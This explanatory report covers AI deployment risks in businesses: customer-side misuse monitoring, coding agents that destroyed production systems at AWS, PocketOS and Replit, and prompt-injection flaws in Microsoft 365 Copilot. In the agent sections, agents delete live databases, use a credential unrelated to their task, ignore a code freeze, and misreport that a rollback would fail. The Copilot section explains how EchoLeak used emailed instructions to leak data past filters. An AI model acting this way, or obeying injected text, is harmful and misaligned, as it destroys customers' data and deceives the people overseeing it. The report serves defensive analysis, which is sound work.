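In late November, TMTPost's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering Private Safety Processing as part of a package called Private Intelligence. The other part, Private Inference, isolates a customer's data while the model processes it, so that OpenAI cannot see the data even then. OpenAI was testing it with a small group of customers.

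### Who is better placed to review an alert

The bank's staff can find out with one phone call whether an engineer was working at three in the morning, while an Anthropic employee reading the same requests might never be sure. Moving the review to the customer probably improves it for misuse by outsiders or junior staff, if the customer has people to do it.

Reviewing the alerts can take considerable work. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, two of which involve misuse, and its software catches 90% of misuse but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions. The software will produce about 52 alerts a day, about 50 of them false. A large bank can assign analysts to review them, but a small health company may stop reading them after a week. Gogia similarly said of OpenAI's system that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

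Customer review fails when the customer is the one misusing the model. If criminals set up a front company, for example, they would receive the alerts about their own misuse. Anthropic would receive its own alert and could close the account, but it would have to decide without reading what the account had done. Checking customers before they join reduces this risk, so Anthropic has a good reason to restrict eligibility.

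### Endorsements and outside criticism

Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, and the endorsements in its announcement come largely from organisations that took part. Wells Fargo's head of security, for instance, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards and had got exactly what it asked for. The endorsement of OpenAI's system in Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) also comes from Abridge, a company that helped shape OpenAI's practices.

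These organisations know their own legal duties, so their support is good evidence that the arrangement meets them, but it is little evidence of whether the software catches attackers. Stripe, a payments company, also endorsed both versions of Anthropic's policy. On Anthropic's June help page, Stripe's head of security praised the "strong standard" Anthropic was setting for data handling and retention, and in September Stripe welcomed a system that let it keep the logs itself.

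Independent commentators were more sceptical. DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, objected that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". Anthropic's software has to decrypt the records to scan them, wherever they are stored. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging a conversation. Publishing some of the criteria could help attackers avoid detection, but an auditor could check them in confidence.

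Some of the difficulties are technical. In the summary of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such systems. A customer that has checked what one version of the monitor can read and report would have to check again whenever the supplier updates it.

Stored records also create a legal risk. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times obtained a court order that made OpenAI preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the demand did not affect API customers with zero data retention. DeepLearning.AI noted that neither company had said whether a court hearing a suit against the developer could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. Opponents in a customer's own lawsuits might also request the logs.

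### What the developer can no longer observe

Anthropic originally argued that misuse can be spread across accounts, some of which may belong to different customers. Suppose an attacker with keys stolen from 50 companies sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt, six through each company. Anthropic could find the pattern if it held all the records. If each company keeps its own records, each sees at most six suspicious requests, which may be too few to trigger an alert. Anthropic can still compare the alerts it receives, but it can't compare the prompts that triggered them.

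Anthropic also loses a way to improve the monitor. A reviewer who reads flagged conversations learns which alerts were false and occasionally finds a kind of attack nobody had listed. Under the new system, Anthropic learns this only if customers tell it. Help Net Security reports that the stored conversations are not available for training classifiers either.

Anthropic had already ruled out training on these records without permission, so the effect on later Claude models is smaller than it may seem. But a developer can learn a lot from conversations without training on them. OpenAI's study of simulated deployments, for example, measured how often a model gave false reports of its work, though it left out business traffic. Such measurements could include businesses if they were run inside the customer's own cloud account and only the failure rates were sent to the developer. Neither company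 offers this in its announcement.

Existing monitoring targets serious misuse and agents that go beyond what their users intended. It is unlikely to flag an invented reference in a consultant's report or an agent that deletes the wrong records using permissions the customer gave it.

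## Coding agents in live systems: Amazon, PocketOS and Replit

The agents that have done damage at businesses using their own permissions have mainly been coding agents, some of which can change production systems directly. Amazon's cloud division had an outage of this kind in December 2025. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in March 2026, but AI's role in them is disputed. At two much smaller businesses, agents deleted the live database.

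### The cloud outage of December 2025

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a production system, and service was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). This is a common way to repair a test system, which no customer depends on, but in production it takes the service down until the rebuild is finished.

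The disruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says it was limited to one of the company's 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. It was much smaller than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline.

Amazon blames "user error, not AI error". The company says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that a misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

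These accounts are largely compatible. In both, the agent could delete a production environment and no control stopped it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done this by hand. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a fault in it, so the agent's choice of repair matters as well as its permissions.

Employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*) that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

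### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see their account details or product prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed this outage to a faulty code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*.

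Engineers discussed the problems on 10 March, at what Amazon calls a routine weekly meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note in which staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (one fault spread widely) and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The contributing factors they listed included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that the pattern went back to the third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions of the document, and CNBC also obtained internal documents.

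Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company said that none of the outages involved AI-written code.

Most of Amazon's denial is compatible with the briefing note. The note covered several months, while the denial covers a few outages within about a week. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has also made an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote none of the code. Amazon's further claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because by its own account the bad advice came from an AI tool. It would be more accurate to say that the tool contributed to the error and weak safeguards made it worse.

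Corey Quinn, a longtime commentator on AWS, makes a similar objection in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. He writes that AWS normally handles its outages well and with little fuss, but that Amazon published two public rebuttals within three weeks once reports mentioned AI. Amazon sells coding agents to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame "user error". The employees who spoke to reporters may also have had motives, such as dislike of the tools.

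The public evidence shows that an agent deleted a production environment at AWS, that an AI tool's advice contributed to at least one retail outage, and that some Amazon staff had identified AI-assisted changes as part of a wider pattern. It is unclear whether AI caused the six-hour outage, because Amazon did not say in its statement which incident involved the wiki. The deletion from the briefing note is also ambiguous, since staff might have been correcting a mistake or removing something embarrassing.

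This evidence also does not show that AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do. Figures on how many changes its engineers made with and without AI, and how many outages followed each kind, would settle the question, but Amazon has not published them.

### Targets for use and rules for review

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who said people had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but a weekly usage target gives developers no reason to review code more carefully.

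After the December outage, AWS required peer review for production access and gave staff more training. Accounts conflict on the review rules that followed the March outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) and Tom's Hardware reported a new requirement for senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and confirms only that it updated its internal guidance.

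Documents obtained by CNBC may explain the difference. Roytburg reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the retail business. Amazon could apply extra checks to every change in those systems without a special rule for users of AI.

Quinn says mandatory review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Roytburg describes the first 14,000 as mostly middle managers, so it is uncertain how many reviewers Amazon lost. But even a company that keeps all its reviewers can run short of them if AI greatly increases the amount of code to review.

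### More changes than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this at another company, a mid-sized maker of customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, counted in merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 of these merged pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

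Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The number of developers also grew, so the company produced 3.1 times as many changes in total. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The company coped largely by having software review the code. The table applies the study's percentages to a starting volume of 100 changes.

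| Changes | Before the AI target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 260 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes completed the process without any human review. Many of the others received only approval without comment.

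Quality did not collapse. The share of changes that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) did not rise. This is reassuring about the average change, but a company suffers from the number of failures, which is the failure rate $f$ multiplied by the number of changes $N$:

$$\text{expected failures} = f \times N$$

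If one change in 500 causes a fault that customers notice, 100 developers making 21.2 changes a month each would cause about four such faults a month. At 44.3 changes each, they would cause about nine, without being any more careless. To get back to four, they would have to cut their failure rate by more than half.

A rare disaster also becomes more likely. If one change in 10,000 causes a major outage, the chance of at least one in a month rises from 19% with 2,120 changes to 36% with 4,430. Many companies would accept more faults in return for twice as many useful features, but they would need to plan for those faults, because the number of people who can repair an outage at night does not grow with the amount of code.

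Researchers in the study compared developers with their own earlier work and estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each produced about 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reverts. The number of reverts therefore rose while the rate per change fell.

Reverts are also an incomplete measure of failure, because they include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to repair by undoing the change, and they leave out the harm from any outage in the meantime. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes in general. Without records of the underlying faults, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

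AI alone may not have caused the doubling, because developers chose when to start using the tools and the company was changing in other ways. The researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is about 1.5 times, and they consider the company a favourable case because it did not limit spending on the tools. The estimate is uncertain, but reviewers had to handle the extra changes regardless of the cause.

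More code also does not mean proportionately more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. The study also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

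Their explanation is that code and human work complement each other, so extra code is worth little without more people to review, test and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with $C$ for code, $H$ for human effort and equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

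If code and human effort both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

This finding makes the rise in failures somewhat less worrying, because code that nobody ships cannot break a live service. But reviewers still have to read a change before they know whether it is worth shipping. Demirer and colleagues also could not measure internal business software, where a company may deploy each merged change within hours.

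### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the deletion.

1. Crane had the agent working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing.
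2. The agent found that its credentials did not match, and tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on Railway's API, including deletion. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this.
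4. The agent sent a single command with the token. Railway accepted it through an older part of its API that did not delay deletions.
5. The volume held production data. Railway's documentation, as Botcrawl notes, said that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, so these disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop it.

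More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could restore the data. PocketOS was running on an older backup with large gaps, and its customers were missing reservations and customer records. Railway later recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but that summary is AI-generated, and Crane's figure seems to be how long he had waited for an answer.

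Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours. It also acknowledged that customers need more help choosing what a token may do, according to a summary of Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS got its data back because its supplier managed to rescue it, but a company cannot count on that.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, an agent on Replit's coding platform deleted a live database, including records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It did not need a misplaced token to do so. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. Before the deletion, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no further changes without permission.

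The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data, so an agent's claim that data cannot be recovered is a poor reason to stop trying.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

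### Why a written instruction is not an access control

Lemkin's freeze was a written instruction to the model. Such an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, sometimes much less, but leaves it possible. The system that receives a command enforces access controls. If an agent's token does not permit deletion, the server refuses the request regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

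Small chances of failure add up, as they do when a model keeps trying to get past a restriction. An agent that obeys an instruction 99.9% of the time will probably break it at least once in 1,000 occasions when it has a reason to. That failure rate may be acceptable for an instruction about code comment style, but not for one that protects a company's only copy of its data.

An instruction can also fail because it does not cover the case. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive git commands, which act on a project's code history, and wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. But the agent had deleted the data through a request to a hosting company, which the git rule did not cover. A model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour that does not give the real cause, so the confession does not prove that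 the agent knowingly ignored a clear prohibition.

An agent may lose an instruction during a long task. ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. She had to switch off her computer to stop it.

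Access controls also fail. Amazon says its own failed in December, and Railway's token allowed far more than PocketOS intended. But a company can list a token's permissions and try a forbidden command on a test system, whereas it has no equivalent way to check whether a model will follow instructions in the future.

### Where each chain could have been broken

Least privilege, separate test data, approval and independent backups act at different points between the task and the loss.

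| Control | PocketOS | Replit | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A token limited to web domains, so that Railway refuses the deletion | Read-only access to live data | A role that cannot delete production environments |
| Separate test data | Staging credentials that cannot reach production | A development copy of the database for the agent | A trial of the repair on a copy of the service |
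| Approval | Confirmation by a person, outside the agent's session | A freeze that the platform enforces until the user lifts it | Agreement from a second engineer |
| Independent backups | A recent copy that the same token cannot delete | The rollback that restored the data | Little help, because the reported harm was downtime |

Least privilege would have been the most direct protection in all of these cases, but it depends partly on suppliers. PocketOS could not restrict its token properly if Railway did not make clear what the token allowed. Least privilege also applies to files. The agent was working on staging and did not need to read a file containing a credential for web domains. Without access to that file, it could not have sent the command.

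Separate test data protects a company only if the agent's access is separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token let the agent act outside it. The software must also be set up to distinguish test environments from live ones. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who made a setup mistake on a new laptop that left his automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Claude Code then destroyed his live website and its database. He recovered the data with help from AWS support.

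An approval step would have made the command wait for Crane, who was watching but could not react within nine seconds. But people stop reading requests that come too often, as the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study suggest. A company should therefore require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, and let the agent edit test files without asking. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly gives people time to notice and object after the command is issued.

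Independent backups are the last protection, and they work even against mistakes nobody predicted. The credentials that can delete the original data must not give access to the backups, and staff should practise restoring from them. A company still loses whatever changed since the last backup. If a rental business backs up every night, a deletion in the late afternoon could erase most of that day's bookings.

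All four controls are worth having because any one may fail, but they help much less if a single weakness defeats several of them. If each control failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. At PocketOS, one token got past the limits on the agent's access, the boundary around staging and the backups. Because those three failed together, they gave no more protection than one control. Even with an approval step, the chance of all four failing would have been about one in 100 at the same failure rate.

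### What carries over to large companies

PocketOS is a small firm that kept its data and its latest backups with one supplier, and a single token could delete both. Lemkin's project, an experiment with a new tool, was even smaller. Large companies usually have separate accounts for production, copies of their data in several places and engineers on call, so an agent is less likely to destroy everything they have. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how likely a bank is to lose its records.

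Large companies also have the problem of excessive permissions. They have many more credentials than PocketOS, and employees who have left may have created some of them for purposes nobody remembers. An agent that searches files for a way past an obstacle may find a credential that no person would have thought to look for. Even Amazon, which sells cloud security controls, had a production role with broader permissions than it expected. If a company lets agents inherit their operators' permissions, the agents run by its most senior engineers will be able to do the most damage.

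Outdated information is probably a bigger problem in large companies. Amazon's retail engineer followed advice based on an old wiki page, and a firm with decades of software has many such pages. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that AI tools will take longer to work well in large organisations because their old code is poorly documented and harder to search. He and colleagues found that AI adoption raised the number of changes by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Large companies may therefore benefit less from coding agents in the old systems where a mistake can do the most damage.

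Companies have an advantage because they already know how to limit what one employee can do alone. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, recommends thinking about agents in similar terms, with access controls, line management and segregation of duties, but adapting these to the ways AI differs from people. For example, agents can act faster than an employee, who may take long enough to delete a database that a colleague asks why. A company that has relied on such informal checks therefore needs to build them into the software before it gives an agent the same access.

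Amazon, Railway and Replit announced fixes to permissions, review, storage and how people use the tools. A company can make most of these fixes without waiting for a better model. The model's developer could train it to stop and ask when credentials do not match, which would reduce attempts to work around the mismatch. But Anthropic could not have known that a token for web domains could also delete PocketOS's database, and PocketOS did not know either.

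## Microsoft 365 Copilot: hidden instructions in company data

The agents at Amazon, PocketOS and Replit did damage without any outside attack, but an assistant that reads incoming email also gives outsiders a way to steer it. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have obtained a company's internal data by sending one email to one employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and says it affected no customers.

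### How the assistant answers a question

Suppose an employee asks Copilot what the company agreed with a supplier about prices. According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, Copilot handles the question in four steps.

1. The employee types the question in an Office program.
2. Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that this employee has permission to open.
3. It adds the relevant passages to the question and sends everything to a language model.
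4. The model writes a reply, and Copilot displays it.

The model did not learn the supplier's prices in training, so it relies on the passages the search returns, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search uses each employee's own permissions, so two colleagues who ask the same question may get different answers.

Some of the best passages will come from the supplier's emails, which someone outside the company wrote. In the third step, Copilot puts this text into the same input as the employee's question and the company's own documents.

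### Why the model has no reliable boundary

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If someone types a database command into the name field of a web form, a well-built program stores it as text and never runs it. A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions written in everyday language. The software around it can mark which passages came from outside, but training only makes the model more likely to heed those marks and doesn't guarantee that it will.

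Training the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would make it fail at legitimate tasks. If an employee asks Copilot to fill in a form according to the attached guide, it should follow the guide's instructions. The same sentence may be legitimate in a manager's email and malicious in a stranger's. The model has to tell the difference from the text, which an attacker can write to mislead it.

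Microsoft (2025) explains that attackers can hide instructions from human readers, for example in white text on a white background, but do not need to. A plain text file, an image or a recording can also carry a prompt injection. Removing hidden text therefore helps only against the less careful attacks.

### What EchoLeak could do

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could have used Copilot to extract company data. The outsider would send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, its search would retrieve the email along with internal material. The model would follow the email's instructions and write sensitive information into its reply, formatted so that the employee's own program would send the information to the attacker when it displayed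 the reply.

The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Accounts differ on whether the employee had to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Copilot scans email in the background. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the employee first asks Copilot a question, which fits Microsoft's description of the product better. This matters little in practice, since people who have Copilot can be expected to use it.

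*EchoLeak*, a page by Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, states that the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot fetched only what the targeted employee was allowed to open, so an attacker could not have copied the whole company's data at once and would have gained more by emailing a finance director than a trainee.

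Copilot already had a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a list of the sites its replies could contact, but EchoLeak got past all three. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot behaved. An attacker can study each control and adjust the email until it passes them all, so several layers protect less against an attack than against accidents.

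In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), Willison identifies three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. Copilot's ordinary work meets the first two conditions, so Microsoft had to rely on blocking every way to send data out.

### How Microsoft responded

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the fix on its servers before the public disclosure on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for a flaw like this. He said Microsoft had needed time to bring in the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

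Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs the service and could repair it for everyone, but they had gone five months without knowing about the flaw. According to Aim, a company could have set Copilot to ignore external emails, but few would have had a reason to give up such a useful source. Aim says Copilot's default settings very likely left most organisations at risk until the repair. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in saying this, although Microsoft also rated the flaw as severe.

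Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, according to GCVE (2025), a public register of software flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 because it did not count the attack as crossing from one protected system into another or as altering data. Both ratings treat the attack as requiring no account and no help from the victim.

There are no known victims. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), records that nobody had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation. But an attacker could use the email to instruct Copilot not to mention it, so an employee would probably have noticed at most a broken image. Any evidence of an attack would have been in technical records, and Microsoft does not explain in the advisory what it checked. Real attacks still seem unlikely, because discovering the flaw took so much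 specialist work.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind and describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. Willison calls it an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Both descriptions fit Aim's explanation that in earlier demonstrations, the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or the attacker could extract only a little data. EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product could have this flaw despite several layers of defence, but not that criminals were using it.

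### The same weakness a year later

On 4 June 2026, Microsoft published an advisory for another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, which researchers at the data security company Varonis found and named. The advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and that nobody had exploited it.

SearchLeak required the victim to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that an attacker could then have obtained emails, calendar entries and files that the victim had permission to access. The most urgent risk was the theft of login codes and password-reset links, which often remain valid for several minutes.

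Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when someone reports a way of getting data out, it looks for variants and tries to block the whole class. SearchLeak shows that at least one route remained. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another flaw that Varonis had found in Copilot, which Microsoft also patched on its servers. In each case, outside researchers reported the problem and Microsoft could repair it centrally, which is how iterative deployment should work. But Microsoft was blocking individual routes for getting data out while the model continued to mix instructions with data.

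### Files that were open to too many people

Copilot can also reveal sensitive information without an attack. Suppose a human resources manager saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company could open. Nobody noticed for years because they had no reason to look there. Then an employee asks Copilot how salaries in the department compare, and its search finds the spreadsheet.

Copilot followed the file's permissions, and the model did what the employee asked. The manager's mistake was harmless only while the file was hard to find. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not help, and a better search would make the exposure worse. The company has to correct the permissions or block Copilot from accessing the folder.

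Microsoft emphasises that Copilot never gives users access to data they could not already open. This protection is important, but customers must still find every file whose permissions are wrong. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides sensitive sites from Copilot. It is available to every organisation with Copilot licences.

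Excessive permissions also make prompt injection more dangerous. An attacker has to get an injection into one of six accounts if only six people can open the salary file, but can use any of 5,000 accounts if 5,000 people can open it. Least privilege therefore limits the damage from both problems, and The Next Web reports that Varonis advised companies to tighten access for this reason.

### The confidentiality failure of January 2026

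Companies can label an email or document as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes labelled items from Copilot. In early 2026 this rule failed, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Customers first reported the failure on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in a notice on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The fault therefore lasted at least several weeks for some customers of a product with 15 million paid seats. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected, but sent replies often include the messages people are replying to.

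An ordinary programming error stopped the rule from working. No prompt injection was involved, and permissions were not excessive, since the emails were in the user's own mailbox. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports Microsoft's assurance that people saw only information they were already authorised to see. The post rightly objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. A law firm may let a lawyer read a client's email but have promised the client that no AI system will process it.

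Office365ITPros points out that every confidential message an employee sends goes into Sent Items, so checking that folder would have been an easy test. The site also wanted Microsoft to explain whether the error had always existed or came from a later change. If a later change caused it, customers could have tested the rule carefully when they adopted Copilot and still lost its protection without warning.

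Microsoft's 2025 article on prompt injection recommends labels and DLP rules to limit what Copilot can retrieve, so that an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal less. The failure was more serious because, for a few weeks, this protection was missing from two folders that often contain confidential material.

Labels can also cover less than an administrator expects. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a label can exclude content from Copilot in certain Office programs but leave it available in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tests a label only in Word could wrongly conclude that it works everywhere. Companies should test labels in each program, and again after updates, using a harmless labelled message with a made-up project name.

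### What each defence can and cannot do

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It uses both because neither stops every attack.

| Defence | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and standing instructions | The model is less likely to follow instructions in outside text | It may still follow some |
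| Marking outside text | The model can see which passages are untrusted | It may ignore the marks |
| Input filter | Blocks text that resembles known injections | New wording can pass, and harmless text may not |
| Limits on outgoing data | Block known ways of sending information out | Designers may overlook a route |
| Confirmation by the user | Stops an action until a person approves it | A leak may not involve any action that needs approval |

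Microsoft marks outside text with a method called Spotlighting. The software may put a random marker before and after the text, insert a symbol between the words, or encode the whole passage so that it looks unlike the user's request. It also adds an instruction for the model not to obey anything in the marked text. A heavily altered passage may be harder for the model to work with.

Requiring users to confirm actions helps prevent unwanted ones. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data leaked when the reply appeared on the screen, and displaying a reply did not require approval.

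The strongest option is information-flow control. The software records which material came from an untrusted source and prevents it from influencing sensitive steps, whatever the model writes. For example, after an assistant reads a stranger's email, the software could stop it from sending anything outside the company until it starts a new task with clean input. That would block a whole class of attacks, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering a customer's email on its own. Reddy and Gujral recognise that stricter separation could also make Copilot less useful by causing it to ignore relevant information.

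### Why a low success rate can still matter

Neither of Microsoft's guides to prompt injection gives a success rate for Copilot's defences, though *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* claims that layers of defence "significantly reduce" successful attacks. The clearest published figures from 2026 are for a model rather than a workplace assistant. In OpenAI's automated tests, 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77%.

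If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 18 at the older rate to have an even chance of at least one success, and about 330 at Astra's rate. With 1,000 attempts at Astra's rate, the chance of at least one success would be 88%. The improvement is large, but an attacker can easily send 1,000 emails.

These rates apply only to malicious text, so the risk depends on how often the model reads a malicious passage, not on how many harmless documents a company has. An email may reach one person, whereas a document planted in a shared folder could turn up in many people's searches. If Copilot retrieved that document for 200 employees, and each reading had a 0.21% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 34%.

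Copilot has 15 million paid users. If it read one malicious email for one in every hundred of them in a year, it would read 150,000 such emails, and about 315 of the attacks would succeed at Astra's rate. Copilot's real rate could be higher or lower, because it has additional filters but attackers would write their emails specifically to pass them.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, but wording that works once will often work again. An attacker who has found such wording can send it to thousands of people, and most of those attempts may succeed until the developer notices. An average over many test attacks is little help in estimating that risk. Tests in which people can revise their attacks are more informative. Microsoft has run a public contest of this kind with more than 800 participants, and has published over 370,000 of their prompts for other researchers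 to use.

### Whether the problem can be solved

Microsoft does not expect to block every injection. In its 2025 article, the company calls injection "an inherent risk" of how language models work and describes reliable detection as an open research problem. In its later guide, it advises companies to "assume indirect prompt injection will happen" and design their systems so that a successful injection does little harm.

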